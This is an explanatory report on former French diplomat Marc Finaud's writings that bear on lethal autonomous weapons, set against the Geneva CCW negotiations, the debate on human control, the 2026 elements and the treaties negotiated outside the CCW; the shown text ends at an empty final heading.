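# Marc Finaud on autonomous weapons and the Geneva arms-control talks

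## Who Marc Finaud is, what he has written, and how the Geneva talks work

Marc Finaud is a former French diplomat who spent eighteen years at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), an international foundation that trains officials and does research on security. Most of his writing is about nuclear weapons. Governments have held talks in Geneva since 2014 on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. In twelve years, the talks have produced a set of principles and an agreed list of elements for an international instrument, but no binding rule.

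Finaud has not published a study of autonomous weapons. He has written about armed drones, the humanitarian case for banning weapons and the state of arms control in Geneva, all of which come up in the LAWS talks. Readers have to infer his view of autonomous weapons from this related work, and they can easily credit him with more than he wrote.

### A career in diplomacy and training

Marc Finaud was a diplomat from 1977 to 2013, according to his GCSP profile page, *Mr Marc Finaud*. He had bilateral postings in the Soviet Union, Poland, Israel and Australia, and served in missions to the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the United Nations and the Conference on Disarmament, the standing Geneva forum for negotiating arms-control treaties. He spent his last nine years as a diplomat on secondment to the GCSP, then stayed there until 2022, training diplomats and military officers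 in arms control and international security. Between 2013 and 2015 he was also a senior resident fellow in the weapons of mass destruction programme at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. He remains an associate fellow of the GCSP.

The CCW's parties first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, at the suggestion of Brazil and France (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*). By then Finaud had been on secondment for nine years. Nothing in his published career places him in a LAWS negotiation, so on this subject he is at most an outside commentator. He does know consensus diplomacy firsthand from the Conference on Disarmament, which, like the CCW, works by consensus.

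### The texts that bear on autonomous weapons

The GCSP publishes a list of his writings, interviews and broadcasts that runs to early September 2024. It has well over a hundred written items, the bulk of them on nuclear deterrence, Iran's nuclear programme, a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the arms trade. No title concerns autonomous weapons. The entries closest to the subject are these:

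- *Humanitarian Disarmament: Powerful New Paradigm or Naive Utopia?* is a GCSP research paper of February 2017, with no co-author on the list. Its subject is the practice of banning or limiting weapons because of the harm they do to people.
- *Regulating and Limiting the Proliferation of Armed Drones: Norms and Challenges* is a GCSP paper of 10 August 2020, again with no co-author on the list. Of everything he has written, its title comes nearest to LAWS.
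- Three shorter pieces deal with institutions, and the list gives him as sole author of each: a magazine article of June 2018 on whether Geneva can again become "the City of Disarmament", a chapter on disarmament in Geneva in a 2020 book on a century of multilateralism, and a GCSP opinion piece of 16 October 2020, "Multilateralism and Arms Control: The End of an Era?"
- "La guerre du futur" ("The war of the future") is an hour-long debate on Radio Campus Paris, from 25 March 2021. It is a spoken exchange, so only what Finaud himself says in it counts as his.
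- "Des robots tueurs ont-ils fait leurs premières victimes en Libye ?" is an article in the Swiss daily *Le Temps* of 2 June 2021, asking whether killer robots had claimed their first victims in Libya. The journalist Simon Petite wrote it. It appears on Finaud's list among interviews and citations, which makes him a source for the article and not its author.

A search of the list for the word "autonomy" finds many more items, nearly all of them irrelevant. "Can Autonomy Fulfil the Right to Self-Determination?" (2010) and "Autonomy: The Key to Many Conflicts" (2014) are about self-government for territories, as are many press items on Morocco's plan for Western Sahara. Finaud's chapter on hypersonic missiles, in a collection on new technologies and strategy, is closer to the subject. Initiatives pour le Désarmement nucléaire (IDN), a French group that campaigns for nuclear disarmament, published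 the collection in November 2021.

In 2026, after the list ends, Finaud wrote a long criticism of Emmanuel Macron's speech of 2 March on French nuclear deterrence, signing as vice president of IDN. The article doesn't discuss autonomous weapons, but it shows his habits as a critic. He compares a government's announcements with the treaty commitments it has accepted, and he cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as proof that law and cooperation can all but eliminate a class of weapon. Extending these arguments to LAWS would mean guessing at his views.

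The gap in the list is good evidence that he wrote no paper on the subject before September 2024. It is weaker evidence about what he has said aloud, because the list includes only "selected" interviews and leaves out eighteen years of teaching.

The GCSP took a public position on LAWS after Finaud had left its staff. It delivered a general statement at the Geneva talks on 5 March 2024 (GCSP, 2024). Its *Submission on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) followed on 24 May and names four contributors: Federico Mantellassi, Simon Cleobury, Jean-Marc Rickli and Nicolò Borgesano. Finaud was an associate of the centre at the time but is not among them, and his association does not show that he shares its views.

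### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition at the head of this section follows the one that, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, has historically been at the centre of the CCW debate. The words "once activated" mean that a person switches the weapon on, and may also limit where and for how long it operates. The weapon is autonomous because nobody then picks the particular target. The definition therefore excludes a drone that flies itself to an area and waits for an operator to choose a vehicle and fire, however advanced its navigation. It does cover a munition that circles the same area, matches what its sensors detect against a stored profile and dives without an operator's approval.

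Borderline cases make LAWS hard to define. Some armed forces use software that proposes targets for a person to approve. A human still intervenes, but SIPRI notes an argument that such systems raise the same legal and ethical concerns and belong in the talks anyway, since the official subject is "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS, a looser phrase than LAWS alone. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons", a term they used to include robots under only limited human supervision. Blanchard and Goussac write that the two groups saw older automatic defences, such as close-in weapon systems and sentry systems, as forerunners of these weapons. A definition might therefore be broad enough to cover equipment that armies already own, or so narrow that it covers almost nothing.

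That is one reason the argument has lasted so long. In October 2025, after a session she thought productive, Liu (2025) still counted the definition among the main disagreements in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In its May 2024 submission, the GCSP had judged that a weapon able to track, select and engage a target on its own after activation was already technically possible, but thought it unlikely that anyone had yet used one fully autonomously.

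### How a protocol comes about

The CCW's main treaty is largely procedural. The actual bans and limits are in its protocols, which cover such things as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state that joins the convention chooses which protocols to accept, so a new protocol on LAWS would bind only the states that consented to it.

Any party may propose a new protocol. The natural place to do it is a Review Conference, where the parties periodically take stock of the whole treaty. The provisional agenda for the seventh, in November 2026, had an item for such proposals. But someone must first negotiate a text for the parties to adopt, which is why much of the diplomacy concerns mandates, the instructions on what a subordinate body may work on and for how long.

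For LAWS that body is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). It is open to every CCW party, although its name suggests a small panel of specialists. Other states, international organisations and campaign groups may also attend. A decision passes through three stages. The parties give the GGE a mandate at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference. The GGE then argues over drafts and adopts a report. Finally, the parties decide what to do with the report. Each stage requires consensus, so any party can block a decision by objecting.

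The *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW ("High Contracting Parties" is the treaty's term for its member states) reproduces the GGE's November 2023 mandate in full. The GGE was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meet for ten days a year, finish preferably before the end of 2025, and report to the Seventh Review Conference. Leaving the instrument's nature open let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted at most a voluntary code work on the same draft, because neither side had conceded anything about what the draft would become.

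The process can fail at the second stage as well as the third. When the GGE cannot agree on a substantive report, its chair may issue a summary of the discussion instead. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that this happened with the group's 2020 work. The chair's summary set out possible elements for consensus and several policy options, from a binding treaty to no new measures. Such a summary may be useful to the next round of talks, but the group has not agreed to it.

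### What one objection can do

Suppose that 127 of the CCW's 128 parties want a mandate to negotiate a protocol on LAWS, and one does not. The president of the conference reads out the draft decision and asks whether anyone objects. That party says it cannot join the consensus, and the other 127 cannot outvote it. The president can suspend the meeting and look for softer wording, such as "consider" instead of "negotiate", "instrument" instead of "protocol", or a sentence that postpones the question of legal form. If the objector accepts, all 128 adopt the weaker mandate. If it still refuses, there is no new mandate, and the GGE has no authority to continue once the old one runs out.

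A state that wants no new rules loses little if the talks lapse, whereas the other 127 lose the forum. They therefore have every reason to settle for softer wording, and the objector knows it. The objector is using its place in the talks to stop other states from writing a rule under this treaty, even though it would never have had to join the protocol containing that rule.

The rule also applies to administrative matters. In September 2025 the three regional groups of states reported that none of them could find a candidate to chair that year's meeting of the parties. A month later the Non-Aligned Movement put forward Uganda's ambassador, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero, on the understanding that the parties would cut the meeting from three days to one and hold no general debate. The parties approved this by a written silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless somebody objects before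 a deadline. At the meeting, they took only the administrative decisions needed to continue the convention's work in 2026, including ten more days for the GGE.

### From 2014 to 2026

The parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference set up the GGE in 2016, and it first met in November 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed the GGE's eleven non-binding guiding principles and gave it two more years to work on a "normative and operational framework". The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, extended the work into 2022, and the mandate on elements of an instrument followed in November 2023. A second forum opened that December, when the UN General Assembly in New York adopted its first resolution on LAWS, and informal consultations took place there in 2025. In Geneva the GGE worked through successive drafts, which delegates called the rolling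 text, and adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Seventh Review Conference, held that November, gave the GGE 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument and left open whether the result will be binding.

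## Armed drones, human control and the 2019 guiding principles

Finaud wrote the 2020 paper on armed drones with Cholpon Orozobekova, a researcher at the Bulan Institute for Peace Innovations in Geneva. The title page lists her first, though Finaud's publication list names no co-author. Her master's thesis at Geneva's Graduate Institute, *Proliferation of UAVs* (Orozobekova, 2019), covered the same subject and has a subtitle nearly identical to the joint paper's title, so the project may well have started as hers. The paper doesn't specify who wrote which parts, so its findings belong to both authors.

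### Who gets armed drones

In *Regulating and Limiting the Proliferation of Armed Drones*, Orozobekova and Finaud (2020) review four arrangements that might restrain exports. They find that none effectively restrains all three countries that dominate the market, the United States, China and Israel.

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), in force since 2014, is the only one that legally binds its members. Its text does not mention drones but covers them indirectly, because a state may not define combat aircraft more narrowly than the UN Register of Conventional Arms does, and since 2016 the Register has had a subcategory for uncrewed combat aircraft. The authors find weaknesses in reporting and membership. States report their transfers in good faith, and the treaty's secretariat has no mandate to compare an exporter's report with an importer's. The share of states that filed the required report also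 fell, from 79 per cent for 2015 to 60 per cent for 2018. In June 2020, 56 states had not signed the treaty and another 32 had signed without ratifying it.

The Register is voluntary. China's report for 2017 listed no armed drones, although the authors say it had been exporting them to dozens of countries. Israel had never reported a drone transfer.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an association of 35 states founded in 1987, classifies drones, like missiles, by range and payload. Its top category starts at a range of 300 km and a payload of 500 kg. A small drone carrying a few kilograms of a biological agent falls below that threshold. By one estimate, small drones made up as much as 80 per cent of the market. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states exchange information on arms deliveries every six months, lists armed drones but cannot enforce anything, and China and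 Israel belong to neither group.

The six recommendations follow from these gaps:

- Bring the main producers and exporters into the ATT.
- Update the MTCR's guidelines to cover the most lethal armed drones, floating the proposals first among the 140 states that subscribe to a separate code of conduct on ballistic missiles.
- Align the memberships of the MTCR and Wassenaar, then approach the outsiders together.
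- Have the leading exporters, above all the United States, persuade others to set new norms.
- Draw China into the ATT and the other regimes.
- Build international standards on a declaration that 53 states made in 2016, starting with a high-level meeting.

The advice on China was partly out of date when the paper came out. The main text treats China as outside the ATT, but an endnote records that it joined on 6 July 2020, a month before publication.

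Orozobekova and Finaud mention autonomy in only one sentence, in a passage on Turkish drones in Syria. They describe the Songar, a Turkish model with a machine gun or grenade launcher, as "controlled by artificial intelligence" and capable of flying in swarms. They take the description from a *New Scientist* article and don't discuss it further. They don't discuss human control, LAWS or the CCW, and the only group of governmental experts they mention reviewed the UN Register in 2013. They cite Noel Sharkey, a roboticist well known for campaigning against autonomous weapons, only on how China found a gap in the drone market.

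The omission is reasonable for a paper on exports. The MTCR treats drones according to their range and payload, so a remotely piloted model and one that picks its own targets get the same treatment if their range and payload are the same. But because of the omission, a government could carry out all six recommendations without placing any limit on autonomy.

### Eleven principles and no new duty

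The CCW parties endorsed their eleven guiding principles on LAWS in November 2019, nine months before the drone paper appeared. Four of the principles are about law and responsibility. Under these, international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to the weapons. "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Human-machine interaction, which "may take various forms", should ensure that any use complies with international law. States must also ensure accountability, partly by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

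Three more principles apply before a weapon is fielded. States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They should consider security against hacking and the risks that terrorists acquire the weapon or that it proliferates. They should also assess and reduce risks during design and testing. The drone paper's concern about proliferation relates to the second of these principles, although the paper does not make the connection.

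The remaining principles have little to do with the use of force. States should consider how the technology might help them comply with IHL, should not anthropomorphise it and should not hamper its peaceful uses. According to the eleventh principle, the CCW "offers an appropriate framework" for the issue. This wording favours the CCW as a forum but, by using "an", does not exclude others.

The 2019 guiding principles are non-binding and add no legal duty. Where they use "must", they mostly restate obligations that states already had, such as the weapons review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties. Elsewhere they usually use "should". They do not include the phrase "meaningful human control", and "control" appears only in the reference to the chain of command, which any organised army already has. Under the principle on human-machine interaction,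 the "quality and extent" of that interaction depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics, so a government can argue that programming a munition before launch is enough.

Some governments wanted that latitude. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States said it had deliberately chosen its standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", to permit weapons programmed to make targeting-related "decisions". Under that standard, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch a weapon that then selects its target.

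### What meaningful human control would ask of an operator

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the weapons-review rule, did much to put meaningful human control on the agenda. Article 36 (2016) argued that the talks should start from the form of control people need when a weapon identifies a target, selects it and applies force. Delegates could then postpone the argument over the line between automation and autonomy.

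Before launch, the operator has to know what the weapon's sensors respond to, how it is likely to behave, and who and what is in the area. Limits on target, place and duration keep that knowledge valid while the weapon is in use. If a munition may attack only an active military radar inside a two-kilometre square for ten minutes, its operator can have a fair idea of what it might hit. If it may attack any vehicle across a district for six hours, the operator's knowledge may be out of date by the time it strikes. The ability to intervene lets the operator respond to what they failed to foresee, but it requires a working data link, enough time to react and enough understanding to see that something is going wrong.

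These parts can compensate for one another to a degree. If an enemy jams the link, nobody can call off the attack, so human control depends entirely on what the operator knew and the limits set in advance. A research paper for the German parliament, Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), lists similar criteria, including understanding of the system, predictability and an effective means of intervening. It treats swarms and weapons that have lost their data link as special cases.

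In September 2025, Pakistan's delegation proposed another distinction to the GGE, between human judgement and human control. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to carry out those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. An operator could have one without the other. For example, someone supervising forty drones may have a stop button for each but no time to judge any of their targets.

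The vagueness of the phrase matters because, if nobody defines it, a state can put a person in front of a screen and call the result control. The GCSP raised this concern at the GGE in March 2024. It warned of "nominal human control" and cited research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions, which it said grows as systems become more autonomous. Whatever adjective states chose, it wanted a person with the contextual understanding and the mental and physical capacity to question what the system proposes or does. It also asked states to consider how to verify this. In a written submission that May, it added that control is more than the physical ability to approve or stop an action, and called on states to specify the limits on design and use that real control would entail. These are the institution's views, set out after Finaud had left its staff.

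Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics, accept that "meaningful human control" is a placeholder and try to define it with a possible CCW protocol in mind. This is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, since IHL already relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", whose meaning lawyers have worked out. It is a weaker answer to the charge that human control may be only nominal, because an operator can meet every written criterion and still approve whatever the machine suggests. Some military lawyers think the only question is whether the weapon can select and attack targets lawfully, however much or little a person does.

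### What the 2026 elements contain

By 2025 the GGE's working phrase had changed. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a paper from the chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the final session a year later, two civil society groups held a side event whose title included the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

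Paragraph 25 of the elements that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 describes a LAWS as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" and capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegates that the new words meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because sensors and software in a network can operate together with a weapon without being built into it. The word "capable" widens the definition further, and states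 might have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon.

The text became weaker on human control in its last three months. The South Korean weekly 한겨레21 compared the final report with the chair's draft of 5 June in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). The draft said that using LAWS in accordance with IHL requires "human judgement and control". Delegates argued over whether to write "control and human judgement" instead. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted to keep the original order, which makes clear that the control, too, has to be human. According to the magazine, the United States and others had "human control" removed.

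As a further safeguard, the June draft would have required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a LAWS operates. Russia, India and Israel objected on 2 September that some of these terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham supplied definitions the next day, and Italy defended traceability and explainability as protection against unintended attacks. None of the four terms is in the final report.

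Another clause prohibited the use of LAWS where the attacker could not anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires. Israel replied that the law requires only a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack. The United States thought the clause duplicated a more general one on compliance with international law. Austria answered that it had been in the draft for a long time without objection. The clause was also removed, along with a cap on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself and a rule against substantially changing its targets or mission without a person's action or approval. On these points the elements require nothing beyond existing law.

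Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. That seems right about the definition, but on human control, negotiators would have to reopen arguments that the June draft had appeared to settle.

### A worked case: the Kargu-2 in Libya

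In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on the 2020 fighting in Libya, in which Turkey supplied drones to the government side. One was the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives onto its target. An operator can fly it by hand or let it steer itself by machine vision. The panel wrote that retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". It added that the systems' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

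Headlines about the first killer robot soon followed, but the panel never established that a Kargu-2 killed anyone without supervision. Its phrase "remotely engaged" suggests an operator, "or" leaves open which machine attacked, and the sentence about the data link describes only what the weapon could do. It is also unclear whether there were casualties. According to a news story preserved as News Sniffer's *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, the panel had not said whether there were any. James Vincent of *The Verge*, whose article the Red Cross reprints in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, did find "significant casualties" in the panel's text, but as the result of drones and autonomous weapons together.

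Finaud was a source for the *Le Temps* article on the case, but the article's entry on his publication list doesn't show whether he thought killer robots had claimed their first victims.

Such an attack would violate the guiding principles only if it already violated IHL. Whoever ordered the launch remains responsible for it. The drone's programmers supplied human-machine interaction at an early stage, and UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* calls the programming "a form of human control". The principles set no minimum for human-machine interaction that this programming would fail to meet.

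The Kargu-2 is easier to classify under the 2026 elements. UNIDIR placed it in a grey zone, partly because it probably could not rank its objectives or adapt its tactics, but paragraph 25 requires neither ability. If the panel described the munition correctly, it is a LAWS, even when a person flies it manually, because the test is what the weapon can do.

Whether the attack was lawful is harder to settle. Retreating fighters are still lawful targets, but the wounded and those who surrender are not. The June draft would have given an investigator specific questions: whether the unit could foresee and limit the effects, how many attacks the drone could make by itself, and whether anyone could reconstruct what it had done. Without those clauses, the investigator has to work from the general duty to verify targets. Sari (2026), in a separate paper on target selection, argues that this duty applies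 to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so nobody can fully meet it when the weapon is activated. If so, a unit that launches a munition with no data link, and cannot know whom the munition will find, has left part of the verification to the machine.

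## Why consensus has blocked a treaty mandate, and the case for other forums

The CCW's last two Review Conferences ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on LAWS. At the sixth, in December 2021, Russia, India and the United States opposed one. The United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct earlier that month. The parties agreed only that the GGE should meet for ten days in 2022 and keep considering possible measures, again by consensus.

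### The word "negotiate"

The GGE adopted its elements on 4 September 2026, which gave delegates a text to work from at the next conference. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented them to a preparatory meeting the following week. An unofficial machine transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, records the group's two recommendations: that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, and that it decide by consensus how the group would continue. The group had not recommended negotiations, so delegates had yet to argue over whether to open them.

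Austria immediately complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, but still wanted to negotiate from it. So did Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and South Africa, among others. Ireland cited two joint statements from the week before, one that Brazil had read for 47 states and another from Algeria for the African parties. The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used about a dozen synonyms for "finished" to argue that the old mandate was exhausted. Panama suggested that if the parties merely renewed the mandate, they should cut the meetings to five days a year.

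Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the conference. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, marking them as disputed, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the draft used the term "framework protocol", which hardly anyone seemed to understand. Overnight this became simply a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the GGE's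 task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold attributes the last deletions to Russia, whose delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. He favours a treaty and was writing about closed meetings, so his account of who objected to which word deserves some caution. Other reports support his main point. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swissinfo article that names the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate, and JURIST reports that Washington preferred voluntary norms.

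The usual count of states in favour of a treaty is 98. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, published it halfway through the conference under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, which is a looser test. Either way, they are a large majority of the states at the conference.

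The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward, while Løvold called it non-committal. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the GGE must now write an instrument rather than just list elements for one. But Russia and the United States can still block the text and any later decision to make it binding.

### The objections and the replies

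Russia argues that existing IHL is enough. Its delegate told the September meeting that there were no convincing arguments for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". Russia accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to choose the form it takes. Austria replied that this would produce a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and weaken the law. The ICRC added that the elements mostly recall general rules and don't give the people who build and use these weapons the specific guidance they need. The treaty's supporters have the stronger argument. If every state sets its own standard of control, nobody can show that a state has failed to meet it. The CCW also has a precedent for a preventive rule. Its parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before these were in general military use, even though IHL already applied to them.

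Another objection is that a treaty could sacrifice the benefits of LAWS. Russia said that they have big advantages and could reduce harm in war, and India warned against stigmatising the technology. This is a serious argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but most of the treaty's supporters want a two-tier instrument that would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. The ICRC wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. An autonomous missile that attacks warships could remain lawful under such a treaty. The objection is stronger against the ban on targeting people, since a government may believe that a well-designed machine would make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier.

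For years, opponents could also say that nobody had defined the weapon. That argument became harder to make in September, when the GGE agreed on a characterisation, which the American delegate praised as one of the group's two main advances. The United States now says that the group needs more time for other questions, such as how particular rules of IHL apply and when a modified system requires a new legal review. It proposed a mandate of several years, with more sessions and technical subgroups. Norway answered that negotiators could settle these questions themselves and consult experts along the way, as CCW parties did when they negotiated on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s.

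Those talks produced a protocol in 2003 under the same consensus rule, so the rule alone does not explain the deadlock over LAWS. The rule stops a treaty when some state cares enough to object, and here the objectors include two of the largest military powers.

### What Finaud says about earlier bans, and about consensus

In several short texts written after his February 2017 Geneva Paper on humanitarian disarmament, Finaud explained how weapons come to be banned. In July 2017, three days after 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, he published a GCSP editorial that refers readers to the Geneva Paper for the "humanitarian approach" behind the ban. In *A Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons*, Finaud (2017) wrote that civil society groups had campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions and had then found "champion states" willing to promote a treaty. The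 campaign for a nuclear ban used the same method, and it gained support partly because the nuclear-armed states frustrated everyone else by refusing even to discuss the matter seriously.

Finaud (2018) described the motive in *Can the Humanitarian Paradigm Be Applied to Nuclear Weapons?*, a paper for a conference at the Geneva Academy in May 2018. Civilians suffer most from the uncontrolled spread of weapons such as mines and small arms, he wrote, and campaigners used this to make diplomats ask what a weapon does to people instead of what it does for a state's security. Finaud granted that the approach "may seem utopian or naive if not risky" to self-described realists, but replied that it had already changed how the international community discusses nuclear weapons.

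Finaud is more cautious about results. In 2017 he thought the nuclear-armed states were unlikely to shift dramatically, and in 2018 he wrote that it "remains to be demonstrated" whether the approach can persuade states that still consider nuclear weapons legitimate. He expected the ban to first influence allies under a nuclear umbrella, countries that host the weapons or let them pass through, and banks and companies that invest in making them. He thought the treaty might enter into force in less than two years, but it took until January 2021.

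Neither text mentions autonomous weapons. Summarising the American writer Ward Wilson in the 2018 paper, Finaud calls nuclear weapons clumsy relics in an age of "smaller, more intelligent, more precise weapons". Governments that defend LAWS make much the same claim for precision, so the passage fits poorly with a ban on such weapons. A course by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, does list LAWS among the weapons that humanitarian disarmament has inspired campaigns against. But it would be an inference to say that Finaud wants a humanitarian ban on LAWS.

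His comments on consensus concern a different body, the Conference on Disarmament. States deliberately gave consensus a central role, above all in nuclear negotiations, at the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament in 1978 (UNODA, 2026). In a GCSP editorial, *The Conference on Disarmament Agrees to Start Working* (2018), Finaud explained that the nuclear-armed states are willing to take part because each member can be confident of protecting its security by vetoing any step. He also called the veto a cause of the Conference's paralysis. The Conference had negotiated nothing since 1996, and states had made four major agreements elsewhere, on landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and nuclear weapons.

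In June 2018 Finaud made the same point about paralysis and alternative venues in a UN staff magazine, but he did not conclude that states should abandon Geneva. According to the GCSP's summary, *Can Geneva Become the City of Disarmament?*, he wanted to revive the city's role. He also praised the "constructive ambiguity" that had let the Conference start work again, but saw little room for compromise on nuclear disarmament itself. In his October 2020 article, *#OnlyTogether Multilateralism and arms control*, he credits the four treaties to a strong will to protect civilians and calls for multilateral answers to global threats, but does not discuss consensus.

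One could fairly extend Finaud's argument to LAWS, though he has not done so himself. The argument would be that a veto keeps the major powers in the talks but also prevents the talks from producing anything, so the other states will eventually leave.

### Four treaties made elsewhere

Landmines and cluster munitions are the closest precedents, because the CCW failed in both cases. At its first Review Conference, in 1995 and 1996, the parties could agree only on tighter limits for anti-personnel mines. Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa in October 1996, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States took part, failed to get the exceptions it wanted and did not sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also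 stayed out of the treaty.

In November 2006 the CCW's third Review Conference refused to open negotiations on a ban on cluster munitions, which are shells and bombs that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Norway called a meeting for the following February, where 46 states promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, and they did. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join the treaty. In 2011 they tried to pass a weaker protocol in the CCW that would have let them keep many of the weapons, but supporters of the ban objected, so the major powers could not get the consensus they needed.

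The General Assembly offers another route, because it decides by vote. It had told the UN conference negotiating the Arms Trade Treaty to work by consensus, partly to bring in the United States. A first session in July 2012 ended without a text. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final draft. Its sponsors took the same draft to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. Russia, China and India were among those that abstained. China joined in 2020, but Russia and India have not, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

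Supporters of a nuclear ban were blocked in the Conference on Disarmament. They held three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear explosions in 2013 and 2014, and discussed legal options in a working group in Geneva. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations that did not require consensus. Finaud recounts that most nuclear-armed states and most of their allies boycotted the process. The final text passed by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

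In all four cases, negotiators mainly had to choose how much to concede to states that might never join. Those working on the arms trade conceded a great deal, and theirs is the only one of the four treaties that any of the three largest military powers (the United States, Russia and China) has joined. The other three treaties contain clearer prohibitions.

### Taking LAWS to New York

The General Assembly already votes on LAWS. It passed its first resolution in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions; Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. The 2024 resolution, which set up informal consultations in New York, passed by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. The 2025 resolution passed by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, and the United States voted against it after supporting the first two. None of these resolutions opened treaty negotiations, so the states that voted for them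 did not necessarily support a treaty.

A General Assembly resolution opening treaty negotiations could probably pass, since 98 states are a bare majority of the UN's 193 members and the Assembly does not count abstentions. It is less clear how many governments that want a treaty are ready to seek one outside the CCW. In September 2026 South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but cautioned in the same speech against moving the discussions to another process. Brazil also thought the CCW the best path, though it said the goal could not be "indefinitely postponed". The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea wanted the work to stay there, and Russia said that discussing LAWS elsewhere would be counterproductive. These governments can also cite the guiding principle that calls the CCW "an appropriate framework".

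After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would have to go elsewhere. The new mandate makes that harder in the short run. The GGE is due to work on a draft instrument until the end of 2028, and a cautious government can say that starting a rival process before the experts finish would be wrong. Governments had no pending draft to wait for during the campaigns on landmines and cluster munitions, because the CCW had settled for tighter limits on mines and refused to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. A meeting of willing states would also need a host, as Canada was for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. In September, the governments most in favour of a treaty were still asking for a protocol to the CCW.

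### Whether a treaty without the main producers is worth having

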